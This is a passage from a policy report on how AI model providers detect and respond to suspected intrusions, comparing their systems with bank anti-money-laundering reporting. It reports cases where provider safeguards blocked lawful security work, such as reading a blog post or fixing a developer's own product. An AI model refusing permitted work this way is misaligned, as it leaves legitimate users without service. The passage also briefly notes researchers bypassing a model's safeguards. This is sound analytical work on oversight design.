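Shared errors improve recall, however. The detector probably finds the more conspicuous intrusions, so a similar second stage might keep nearly all of them. Overall recall could then approach 90 percent instead of 81 percent. A provider that tested only recall would get a good result from a system whose alerts were mostly false.

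A break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how such a mistake could happen. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff tried to analyse the intruder's activity with hosted models. This required submitting large volumes of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The company wrote that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". A second classifier given the same commands would have needed other evidence to tell the two apart, such as confirmation that the logs came from Hugging Face's own servers.

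Two detectors can still complement each other if they work differently. In Anthropic's tests, its probe appeared to detect things that its text classifier missed, and vice versa. But those tests didn't involve intrusions, and both detectors work from the same conversation, which usually doesn't include a penetration tester's contract.

Before relying on the assumption, a provider can test it by running the second stage on two samples of lawful accounts, one drawn at random and one drawn from those the detector flagged. If the second stage's false-alarm rate is much higher on the flagged sample, the provider should use that rate to plan its staffing.

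### Turning alerts into working hours

If people review every alert from the detector and each review takes 30 minutes, the 1,045 alerts need about 520 reviewer hours a day. That is 65 people working eight-hour shifts, or about 90 employees once the provider allows for weekends. If an automated second stage reduces the alerts to 60, reviewing them takes 30 hours, or four people a day. If the two stages make some of the same errors and 340 alerts remain, reviewing them takes 170 hours, or 21 people a day.

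Attacks can happen outside working hours. The intruder at Hugging Face moved through several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Half an hour is enough to read a summary and look at an account's history, but not to investigate an intrusion. If 50 intrusions are running at once and they last ten days on average, about five new ones begin each day. Spending 40 hours on each would take 200 hours a day, compared with 30 hours to review the 60 alerts. Once the second stage works well, staff spend most of their time on the true alerts.

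AI can reduce this work too. Hugging Face used language models to sort its own security alerts, and the combination of several signals exposed the intrusion. Its analysis agents then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But this is one company's account of searching its own systems, where it knew what normal activity looked like, whereas a model provider would be judging the activity of people it doesn't know.

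A provider could also stop reviewing customers it had recently cleared. Many false alerts probably come from the same customers day after day, since a security firm does similar work all year. If 80 percent of the false alerts came from cleared accounts and the provider skipped them, the detector's 1,045 alerts would fall to 245. But anyone who stole a cleared customer's key would then escape review, so a new network address or a sudden rise in use should cancel the clearance.

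### What providers publish about bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes more enforcement figures than most providers. It reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half, and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026).

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
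| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned, as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day. Reviewing each ban for half an hour would have taken nearly 4,000 people, so Anthropic almost certainly made most of these decisions automatically or in bulk. It also received about 2,200 appeals a day. Reviewing those for half an hour each would take about 1,100 hours a day, twice the work that the detector creates in the example.

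Neither percentage in the table measures how many bans were wrong. If everyone whom Anthropic wrongly banned had appealed and won, 0.37 percent of its bans in early 2026 would have been mistakes. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The true number probably lies between these estimates, because people who open accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal, but an innocent person with a free account may also give up. The share of successful appeals could have risen because Anthropic made more mistakes or because it reviewed appeals more generously.

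The figures also tell us little about intrusions, because Anthropic may ban an account for repeated misuse, for breaking the terms of service, or because its owner signed up from an unsupported location. Readers can't calculate the precision of intrusion alerts from the case studies in the company's threat report either, because they would need the number of intrusion alerts and the number that investigators confirmed.

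OpenAI's figures are harder to compare. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 794 government requests for user data and 126,597 child-safety reports, but no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. Its European data for 2025 cover enforcement, but the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that OpenAI counted warnings as suspensions and counted several actions on one piece of content separately. The suspension count therefore overstates how many customers lost access.

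Online platforms reverse their decisions more often than Anthropic does. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million content decisions that users in the EU appealed through the platforms' own procedures. The comparison with Anthropic's 10.6 percent is loose, because these decisions include deleted posts as well as suspended accounts. Still, an appeals procedure can uncover errors on a very large scale.

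### Lawful work that providers blocked

Some providers deliberately accept false alarms. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some queries to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger than at any earlier launch.

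Anthropic soon added another classifier, after Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software weaknesses. It blocked their technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. By September, Anthropic had made its safeguards less sensitive. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that medical and biology questions would trigger 85 percent fewer interventions, and that some users could see about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Changes this large show how much the number of false alarms depends on the provider's choices.

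The number of false alerts also depends on what the provider counts as false. Anthropic intended Fable 5's classifiers to block penetration testing, though it acknowledged that such testing is part of security professionals' ordinary work. In a later document on Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier isn't intended to block. A tester with a client's written permission could therefore lose access without being included in Anthropic's count of false positives. This report section treats that alert as false because the tester is a lawful customer.

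Several complaints concern tasks much further from an attack:

- Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for interesting patterns in some configuration options for git, a program that tracks changes to code. The request produced an error message about an apparent policy violation.
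- SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that Fable 5 rejected even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards.
- ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) tells of a developer who asked Claude Code to look for simple security problems in the developer's own product. The agent found one with a one-line fix, and the safeguards then stopped the work.

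The last case arose even though Anthropic's policy permits such work. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, points out that the usage policy in force since 12 November 2026 allows research on systems that the user owns or operates, and that a block alone doesn't count as a violation. To get an exemption from the blocks, the developer would have had to wait several business days, provide identity documents and give up any exemption from data retention. The developer finished the job with an open-weight model instead. Anthropic says that customers with an exemption may still be blocked from doing permitted work.

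People who publish complaints aren't a random sample of customers, so these cases can't provide a false-positive rate.

### What a false alarm costs under each response

*Silent review* uses the provider's staff time and intrudes somewhat on the customer's privacy, but it doesn't interrupt anyone's work, so a provider can tolerate many false alarms at this stage.

*A warning* can be almost as little trouble if the provider asks the key's owner a clear question, but a vague accusation causes more. In the forum post *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer describes a warning from OpenAI that identified neither the prompt nor the rule behind it. The developer was building ordinary business software and no longer knew which requests were safe to make. This is an unconfirmed account from one customer, but anyone would find such a warning difficult to act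 on.

*Throttling* means limiting what a customer can do, for example by slowing requests, refusing some of them or answering with a weaker model. How much harm it does depends on when it happens. Hugging Face lost access to hosted models while it was investigating a break-in, and switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own hardware. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) says that this delayed the company's response and that most organisations couldn't have made the switch. Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost. It also saw an advantage in the switch, because the stolen credentials in the logs never left its systems.

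A provider could throttle customers secretly to avoid alerting criminals, but customers who don't know about a limit can't appeal against it, and may blame the poor results on their own work. Anthropic tried hidden limits on the use of Fable 5 for AI research and abandoned them within about a day, after a backlash (Fortune, 2026). It called the choice "the wrong tradeoff", though it said that invisible safeguards could be narrow and produce very few false positives (quoted in Willison, 2026).

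Visible throttling can lose the provider business. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions.

*Suspension* can disrupt a whole company. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) is an AI-generated summary of press reports about Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm. In April 2026, Anthropic's automated safeguards suspended more than 60 of the firm's accounts without a clear explanation, which cut employees off from workflows and data. Anthropic later restored access. The summary doesn't include the reason for the suspension, which may have been unrelated to suspected hacking.

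OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that one false alarm can cut off a whole organisation if it doesn't supply identifiers for its users, as with the company's biological and chemical checks. Here, the organisation may lose access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities. Customers who need access back in less than seven days have to contact support. OpenAI says that marking a response as a mistake doesn't immediately lift a check on the account.

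A police report can expose a lawful customer to an investigation that the provider can't stop. Even with 67 percent precision, reporting every alert that remained after the second stage would mean about 20 false reports a day, or more than 7,000 a year.

### A separate threshold for each response

These costs can be compared with the benefit of stopping a crime. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged account is criminal, *B* the harm that a response prevents if it is, and *C* the cost of the response if it isn't. The response does more good than harm when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that

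*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The amounts in the next table are invented and only show how the threshold changes.

| Response | Harm prevented if the alert is true | Cost if it is false | Break-even chance of crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent review | $100,000 | $50 | 0.05% |
| Warning | $20,000 | $100 | 0.5% |
| Throttling for a day | $50,000 | $2,000 | 4% |
| Suspension for a week | $100,000 | $50,000 | 33% |
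| Police report | $100,000 | $500,000 | 83% |

In the main example, an alert from the detector alone has a 4 percent chance of being true. That easily justifies a review or a polite question and is close to the threshold for throttling. After the second stage, the chance is 67 percent, which would justify suspension but not a police report. A provider with a single threshold would either suspend customers on evidence that justifies only a question, or wait for near-certainty before asking one.

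Break-even is too low a standard for the more severe responses. A provider that suspended customers whenever the chance of crime reached 33 percent could suspend two lawful customers for each criminal. This is acceptable under the formula because the benefit to the victims balances the loss to the two lawful customers, but those customers may get no compensation. It would be fairer to require a much higher chance of crime, and to have a person confirm the evidence before a suspension unless an attack is causing damage.

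A suspension also harms some customers more than others. A week without access may be a nuisance to a hobbyist and a crisis for a hospital's security team. The provider could require more evidence before suspending the hospital, but then a key stolen from the hospital would be more useful to criminals. Blocking only the suspicious sessions would reduce the harm from a mistake without making it harder to stop a thief.

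The chance of crime implied by a detector's score depends on the base rate, so the provider can't use the score directly as *p*. If intrusions became ten times rarer in the example, only 0.4 percent of the detector's alerts would be correct, and an alert would no longer justify even a warning. The provider therefore has to base each threshold on the share of recent alerts that investigators confirmed, and check that share again whenever its customers, its models or the criminals' methods change.

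## What anti-money-laundering monitoring has achieved in banks

Banks have spent decades searching for a few criminals among millions of lawful customers, and most countries legally require them to report anyone they suspect. Their experience is the closest large-scale precedent for similar duties on model providers. Investigators search the banks' reports constantly, but most individual reports seem to produce no results, and nobody has measured how much crime the system prevents.

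### From a cash deposit to an investigator

Suppose a customer of an American bank deposits $9,500 in cash on each of four days. The bank had to check the customer's name and address when it opened the account, though field experiments suggest that some firms do such checks badly. It may also know the customer's occupation and usual income.

The bank has to file a currency transaction report for cash deposits of more than $10,000 in a day, whether or not it suspects anything. Launderers often split their cash to stay below this limit, a practice known as structuring, so the bank's software has a rule that flags repeated deposits just under the limit. The four deposits match the rule and set off an alert.

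An analyst then compares the deposits with the account's history. If the customer runs a busy restaurant, the analyst will probably close the alert. Otherwise the alert becomes a case. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the bank may search more of its records and contact the customer before deciding whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). American banks must generally report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, normally within 30 days of detecting them.

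The report goes to a financial intelligence unit, the government agency that collects such reports. In the United States this is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. The British unit belongs to the National Crime Agency, which sends the most sensitive reports to investigators and lets police forces search most of the others. A report can therefore reach an investigator because someone at the unit thought it important, or because a detective searched for a name in it years later.

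FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives 4.1 million for the calendar year, a little over half of them from banks and credit unions. The different periods probably don't explain the whole gap between the two totals. The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) says British firms filed 866,616 reports in the year to March 2025, about 85 percent of them from banks.

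Nobody appears to have published an EU-wide total of suspicious transaction reports for any year after 2014. AML Intelligence's *Number of STRs in Netherlands surges in 2024* (2025) reports almost 3.5 million filings in the Netherlands, up from 2.3 million a year earlier. But Dutch firms report any "unusual" transaction, and the financial intelligence unit then decides which ones are suspicious, so this figure is not comparable with the American or British ones.

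| Step | United States, year to September 2025 | United Kingdom, year to March 2025 | Netherlands, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts inside banks | No national count | No national count | No national count |
| Automatic reports of large cash transactions | 21.5 million | No such system | Part of the total below |
| Reports of suspicious or unusual activity | 4.8 million | 866,616 | Almost 3.5 million |
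| Use by the authorities | 63.9 million database searches | £382.6 million kept from suspects | No comparable figure |

The British sum comes from an unusual procedure. Before a firm carries out a transaction it suspects, it can ask the National Crime Agency for a defence against a later money-laundering charge. If the agency refuses, the police gain time to freeze the money. Firms made 57,666 such requests in the year to March 2025, and the agency took 2.8 days on average to decide, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026).

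### Are 95 percent of alerts false?

The best public figures on alerts come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large American banks by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for such banks. In 2017 the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or about one for every 25 alerts. They employed more than 14,000 people on this and related work and spent about $2.4 billion. That is about $3,750 per SAR, although the money also paid for identity checks and more than 5.2 million reports of large cash transactions.

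People in the industry often say that about 95 percent of alerts are false, but the claim has no clear original source. The survey comes closest to supporting it, with roughly 96 percent of alerts not producing a SAR of their own. That figure doesn't measure how many alerts were false, because an analyst may combine several alerts in one SAR, file a SAR on a lawful customer, or close an alert on a launderer.

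The survey also asked how often the police followed up with the bank about a SAR. Among banks that kept such records, the median was 4 percent of SARs. The Bank Policy Institute later wrote that "only about 4 percent of those SARs" had led to any follow-up, treating the median bank's share as the share of all 640,000 SARs. The figure also leaves out investigators who read a report in the government's database and had no need to call the bank, so it is a poor measure of how many reports were useful.

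Labelling customers as "high risk" did not narrow the search much. The surveyed banks had about 2.36 million customers with this label. At the median bank, about 6 percent of high-risk customers became the subject of a SAR, and the police followed up on 0.3 percent.

FinCEN estimated that each SAR takes 1.98 hours of work, while a later industry survey put the figure at 21.41 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. The Bank Policy Institute (2024) explains that the surveyed banks divided the yearly hours of all their SAR staff by the number of SARs they filed, so the higher figure includes time spent on alerts that did not lead to a SAR. If banks still reviewed 25 alerts for each SAR, 21.41 hours would amount to about 51 minutes per alert, including time spent writing reports. A model provider that budgeted only for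 writing reports would underestimate the work, as FinCEN did.

*Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, estimated that compliance costs at 11 banks ranged from about $14,000 to $21 million in 2018. These costs were generally higher for smaller banks in proportion to their size.

### What investigators do with the reports

GAO surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and found that more than 72 percent had used bank reports in investigations since 2015. Over 85 percent of federal law enforcement agencies could search the report database directly, but only 54 percent of state agencies and 1 percent of local ones could, according to American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*. Agencies without direct access had to ask for individual reports.

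Criminal investigators at the US tax agency, the IRS, use the reports most systematically. They searched the database in 94 percent of their cases in the 2025 fiscal year (IRS, 2026). Their chief called the reports "often the first signal that something isn't right", but only 11.7 percent of the investigations opened that year began with a bank report. In 88.6 percent, the main suspect had at least one report on file, which suggests that the reports more often helped to develop a case than to start one.

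The FBI linked bank reports to 38.8 percent of its active investigations of complex financial crime and 15.1 percent of its active investigations of international terrorism. It also arrested 5,957 people with some connection to a report. These figures don't measure how many cases would have failed without the reports. Many cash reports concern ordinary business, so a suspect may have one on file that has nothing to do with the crime.

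A report that looks useless on its own may still have value, because investigators in successful cases have pieced together a single crime from records that no one bank held. FinCEN gives awards for investigations that made good use of bank reports, and agencies nominated 37 prosecutions in 2025. Investigators in those cases had reviewed 16,172 reports from 1,414 banks and other businesses, or about 437 reports per case. The cases produced 96 convictions and $1.1 billion in seizures. They aren't typical, because agencies nominate their best work.

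Europe's best-known figure is much less favorable. *From Suspicion to Action* (2017), by the EU police agency Europol, found that about 10 percent of reports led to further investigation after the intelligence units received them, a share unchanged since 2006. Britain and the Netherlands supplied about two thirds of the reports, so the average depended heavily on how those two countries defined and counted them. Europol also couldn't count reports that detectives first used after the study. Some good reports may go unused because nobody has time for them. The European Commission's *Financial investigations* attributes the limited use of such investigations partly to a lack of police capacity.

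Banks rarely learn which of their reports helped. According to the ABA Banking Journal, GAO found in 2022 that American law enforcement agencies largely don't record how they use the reports, which prevents FinCEN from giving banks full feedback. FinCEN's British counterpart doesn't routinely update reporters either. A bank can count the alerts its analysts closed, but it usually can't find out whether the ones they reported were useful. FinCEN surveys users of its search tool, and 91 percent of about 1,400 respondents called the data valuable, though FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness.

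### How much criminal money the authorities recover

Researchers often judge the whole system by comparing the money authorities recover with the money criminals make. Europol estimated in *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) that EU countries ultimately confiscated about 1.1 percent of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014. Ronald Pol, a financial crime researcher, estimated in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times as much as authorities recover.

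Nobody knows the amount of criminal money, so these percentages are rough. A common United Nations estimate of the money laundered each year is $800 billion to $2 trillion. But even if Pol's percentage were ten times too low, authorities would still be recovering less than 1 percent, so the finding that criminals keep nearly all their money is fairly secure.

This is less clear evidence of what bank reports achieve, because authorities also seize money without them, and the reports can help to convict people whose money has gone. In Britain, reports assisted in taking or freezing £230.4 million in the year to March 2023, 36 percent of all the money that authorities denied to criminals that year, according to the UK government's *Economic Crime Plan 2*. A report could have "assisted" by providing anything from a decisive lead to a minor detail.

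Seizures also don't measure deterrence. Criminals who avoid banks for fear of being reported may have to carry cash, pay middlemen or give up some schemes, and none of this appears in the seizure totals. The price of laundering is one clue to the size of this effect. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) cites estimates that professional launderers charge 5 to 15 percent of the amount they launder. Criminals lose much more to these fees than to confiscation, but launderers would charge some of the fee even if banks did no monitoring, and no study has separated that part from the part that monitoring adds.

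A SAR doesn't necessarily stop the transaction, either. In 2020 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the FinCEN Files, an investigation based on leaked SARs. It found that banks in the United States had reported more than $2 trillion in transactions as suspicious, but the money had generally gone through anyway.

FinCEN has had better results with a smaller programme for victims of online fraud. Victims or their banks report a recent theft, and FinCEN asks its foreign counterparts to help stop the money. In the 2025 fiscal year, victims reported losses of $362.6 million. Foreign partners froze half of this money, and victims got back $95.5 million, or 26 percent of their losses. The programme handled only 392 referrals, and agencies may have chosen cases where recovery looked possible. But each referral came with a known victim, a known loss and someone ready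 to act quickly, which most SARs lack.

### Why banks may report too much

The usual explanation for the large number of weak reports is that regulators can fine a bank for failing to report a launderer, but a bank normally faces no penalty for reporting an innocent customer. This holds even for customers as prominent as the former presidential candidate Bob Dole, whom a bank once wrongly reported. Takáts built the first formal model of the effects of this incentive.

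In the model, a bank pays to examine a transaction, receives an imperfect signal about it and decides whether to report it. The government then investigates and fines the bank if it finds laundering that the bank had not reported. Let *q* be the chance that a transaction is laundering, *d* the chance that the government discovers it without a report, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of filing a report. Once the bank has examined the transaction, it saves money by reporting whenever

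*q* × *d* × *F* > *c*.

Suppose a report costs $100 and the government discovers 10 percent of unreported laundering. Suppose also that a suspicious transfer has a 10 percent chance of being criminal and an ordinary one has a 0.1 percent chance.

| Fine for each missed case | Expected fine on an unreported suspicious transfer | Expected fine on an unreported ordinary transfer | What the bank reports |
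|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $50 | $0.50 | Nothing |
| $100,000 | $1,000 | $10 | Suspicious transfers |
| $2,000,000 | $20,000 | $200 | Every transfer |

A larger fine can give the government more data but make launderers much harder to find. If the bank handles 1,000 suspicious and 99,000 ordinary transfers, a fine of $100,000 leads it to file 1,000 reports, of which 100 concern laundering. With a fine of $2 million, it reports all 100,000 transfers, of which 199 concern laundering. Investigators who have time to examine 500 reports at random would find about 50 launderers in the first case and one in the second.

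Takáts calls this "crying wolf". In the extreme case, banks report every transaction, and investigators can't use the reports to decide which ones to examine. The government then catches no more launderers than it would with no reports, and society also pays for the monitoring and paperwork.

In Takáts's model, the government may have to lower the fine when laundering becomes more harmful, to keep banks' reports useful. Greater harm gives the government good reason to investigate harder. If it discovers 30 percent of unreported laundering instead of 10 percent, the bank in the example starts to report everything at a fine of about $333,000 instead of $1 million. Takáts also recommends charging banks a fee per report. In the bottom row of the table, a $200 fee would raise the cost of a report to $300, and the bank would stop reporting ordinary transfers.

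The conclusions depend on the assumption that a bank cannot convey in a report how strong its suspicion is. Investigators in the model treat all reports alike. Real investigators can search by name, rank reports and read the bank's explanation, so an additional weak report doesn't make the others as much less useful as it does in the example. Weak reports still take time to write and read, and they put more law-abiding people in a police database.

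American data up to 2004 fit the model. Fines and other sanctions grew sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and banks filed more SARs every year, but money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell. This is only a comparison of trends, and prosecutors' priorities could have changed for other reasons, particularly after the September 2001 attacks. A stronger sign is that FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks increasingly filed reports to protect themselves, regardless of whether the activity was suspicious.

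### Two tests with Italian data

Italy's data allow a better test because its financial intelligence unit rates the risk of each report. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) covers 736 banks in 2012 and 2013, about 44 percent of which were inspected. It compares the change in reporting at inspected banks with the change at similar banks that were not inspected.

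Inspected banks filed about 18 percent more reports afterwards. Reports that the intelligence unit rated as high-risk increased about as much as low-risk ones, and the high-risk share of the total did not change significantly, which suggests that the banks were not simply adding poor reports. The increase came mainly from inspections that led to disciplinary action, such as a reprimand or a fine.

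This is good evidence that supervision can produce more useful reports, at least with moderate pressure. It doesn't show what happens under very large penalties, such as those American regulators sometimes impose. FinCEN's civil penalties alone totaled more than $1.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. The inspectors also didn't choose banks at random, and a high rating from the intelligence unit isn't proof of a crime.

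A second study, *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022), reached the opposite conclusion. It looked at Italian provinces between 2009 and 2012, after a reform had told banks to use more of their own judgement, and concluded that banks had probably lowered the amount of evidence they needed before filing a report. Requiring less evidence would catch more launderers and deter others, but it would also produce more false reports.

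The evidence for this is weaker. The researchers couldn't observe the banks' standards, so they inferred them from the ratio of reports to crimes. Their finding that lower standards went with more reports is therefore partly true by construction. They also measured laundering by the number of police reports about it, which can rise because police look harder. Together the two studies suggest that pressure on banks increases reporting, but that the extra reports need not be worse than the old ones.

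Britain offers some evidence that a regulator can cut low-value reports without losing much. In 2023 it raised to £1,000 the threshold below which firms need not ask the National Crime Agency for a defence against money-laundering charges. The agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* says that firms then made fewer requests, with no marked effect on the amount of money denied to suspects. In the United States, a FinCEN analysis that GAO cites found that doubling the dollar thresholds would have cut cash reports by 65 percent and SARs by 21 percent in 2018. The analysis doesn't show how many useful reports would have been lost.

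### Protection for banks, secrecy and closed accounts

Banks would report much less if customers could sue them for it, so the US Bank Secrecy Act protects a bank and its staff from civil liability for filing a suspicious activity report. The Act also forbids them to tell anyone involved in the transaction about the report, because a suspect who learned of it could move the money, destroy evidence or threaten the employee who wrote it. British law has similar rules, and the offence of revealing a report is known there as tipping off.

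Secrecy also usually prevents wrongly reported customers from finding out about the mistake and correcting it. When Anthropic bans an account, the customer knows and can appeal, but SARs have no comparable process. Banks and governments therefore don't learn about errors that reported customers could have pointed out.

Some customers lose their bank accounts as a consequence of monitoring. Banks sometimes drop whole groups of customers whose business they consider too risky or too expensive to monitor, a practice called de-risking. The US Treasury's *De-risking Strategy* (2023) names small money-transfer firms, charities that work in dangerous countries and some foreign banks among the groups most affected. Many of these customers are law-abiding, but banks drop them because checking each one would cost more than the bank earns from them.

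In *Testimony of John Court* (2026), the Bank Policy Institute's general counsel blames bank examiners for many account closures. Court told Congress that banks classify everyday customers as high-risk to satisfy examiners, and that the compliance burden then often makes it unfeasible to keep them. Banks must also report a transaction if they can't identify a lawful purpose for it, which leads to more reports and more closures. The banks that Court represents would save money under lighter rules, and the testimony gives no count of closures. But banks do have an incentive to close accounts they have doubts about, because keeping them risks a fine, while the harm from closing a lawful account falls mostly on the customer.

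### Sharing between banks, and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

A launderer can use several banks so that none of them sees the whole scheme, just as the operator of an AI agent can split an intrusion among several model providers. One of two remedies in American law lets investigators ask banks, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts for a named suspect. In the 2025 fiscal year, investigators sent 1,065 such requests covering 6,883 suspects. They received 64,259 positive replies from almost 14,000 institutions, an average of about nine replies per suspect.

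Banks can also share suspicions directly with one another if they register with FinCEN. More than 7,200 institutions have done so, but only about 1,690 mentioned such sharing in a SAR during the year. They mentioned it in about 65,480 reports, or 1.4 percent of the total. Voluntary sharing works in some cases, but most reports reflect what a single institution knows. Investigators' requests have an advantage because they start with a suspect, so a bank doesn't have to recognise the crime from the part of the activity it can see.

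Recent American reforms aim mainly to reduce weak reports. In October 2025, FinCEN told banks that deposits just under $10,000 don't by themselves require a suspicious activity report. It also gave banks more freedom over how often to review a customer they have already reported, and said they don't have to document a decision not to report. By May 2026, the Treasury had proposed a rule that would let banks focus on their most serious risks. Court welcomed it but warned that examiners might keep punishing small documentation errors. FinCEN's latest yearly figures end in September 2025, before the new guidance, so they can't show whether banks now file fewer weak reports.

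European authorities are trying to make reports easier to compare. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority consulted in 2026 on common standards for reporting suspicions, according to AMLP Forum's *NCA issues latest edition of the SARs Reporter Booklet*. The authority also planned its first joint analysis by national financial intelligence units for the end of the year. Poor reports are also a problem outside Europe and the United States. The Egmont Group (2026), an association of financial intelligence units, found that defensive or badly written reports, particularly from businesses outside finance, give some units little to act on. Model providers would also be new to such reporting.

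### What carries over to model providers

Model providers would face the same incentives as banks. If a law fined them only for crimes they missed, they would have good reason to report every customer who scanned a network, and to close the accounts of small security firms that cost more to check than they pay. Lawful penetration testers could then lose access to models, as money-transfer firms have lost bank accounts.

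But a provider can often explain its suspicion much better than a bank can. A bank sees amounts, names and dates, and may have to guess what a payment was for. A provider that has kept the conversation can often tell an investigator which company an agent entered and what it took, so good reports should be easier to separate from weak ones than in Takáts's model. The provider has less of this advantage if a contract prevents it from storing conversations, and a stored conversation doesn't settle whether the target gave permission. Reading conversations is also more intrusive than checking payment amounts.

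A strict ban on tipping off account holders would suit AI providers badly, because the account holder may be the victim. Criminals take over bank accounts too, and FinCEN's programme for fraud victims froze $21.1 million from such cases in 2025. A bank can call the account's owner to ask about a strange payment, and a provider needs the same freedom when it suspects that someone has stolen a customer's API key. If the law required providers to keep every suspicion secret, the thief could go on using the key at the owner's expense.

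The biggest difference is that no agency collects reports of suspected crime by AI agents the way FinCEN collects SARs, although online platforms do report child abuse material to central bodies. Much of the value of bank reports comes from the database, where a detective can search millions of reports from thousands of firms and find a suspect's name in several of them. If model providers sent thousands of weak reports to different police forces, each force would have to judge its share without seeing the rest. Until a central agency exists, a provider's most useful reports will be those that name a victim, describe the harm and include the evidence, because the recipient can act on them without any other reports.

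Even with an agency, speed would matter more than it usually does in banking. Payment records remain useful for years, and banks can normally take 30 days to file a SAR. An intrusion can cause damage in minutes, and the provider may not keep the conversation for long. FinCEN's fraud programme, which handles a few hundred urgent referrals a year, is therefore a better model for reporting intrusions than the ordinary SAR system, in which millions of reports are stored in a database until someone searches for them.

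## When to report, to whom, and what the law allows or requires

A provider that has found an intrusion can tell the key owner, the organisation under attack, other providers, a government cyber agency or the police. Few laws require it to tell any of them, and American law may restrict what it hands over. The provider's response therefore depends mostly on company policy.

### What providers do now

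Providers normally start by banning the accounts, but what they do next varies, even within one company. When Anthropic found the ShinyHunters affiliates, it also contacted authorities, industry partners and victims. For GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly fifty organisations, Anthropic reports bans and extra monitoring but doesn't say whether anyone warned the education company whose student records the group had taken. It says it shared intelligence "where appropriate" in every case, so it may have done more than it describes.

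Publishing technical traces is another way to reach victims. Anthropic's 2026 report lists some of the network addresses that attackers used and places where they stored stolen data. Defenders can search their own logs for these, which they couldn't do with the 2025 report on GTG-1002.

OpenAI banned accounts and published its findings in its June 2026 report on Chinese influence operations, but the report mentions no referral to the police. Google's threat reports typically describe disabling accounts and improving safeguards. In December 2024, Microsoft also sued a network it calls Storm-2139, which had collected exposed customer credentials and resold access to AI models on Microsoft's cloud. A court order let Microsoft seize a website the network relied on. In February 2025, the company named four alleged members and said it was preparing criminal referrals. A lawsuit is slow and expensive,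 but it can identify the people responsible, whom a ban would only inconvenience.

Providers rarely publish counts of their police referrals. OpenAI made more than 200 between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). They concerned possible violence. OpenAI didn't disclose which agencies received them, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to including those details.

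One of the two cases OpenAI cited as evidence of success is still unresolved. A Brazilian farmer allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers with ChatGPT. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators his queries without ChatGPT's replies.

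Providers have separate rules for answering requests from the authorities. Anthropic requires valid legal process, such as a warrant, unless disclosure might avert imminent physical harm or death. OpenAI received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. It received 28 in the next six months.

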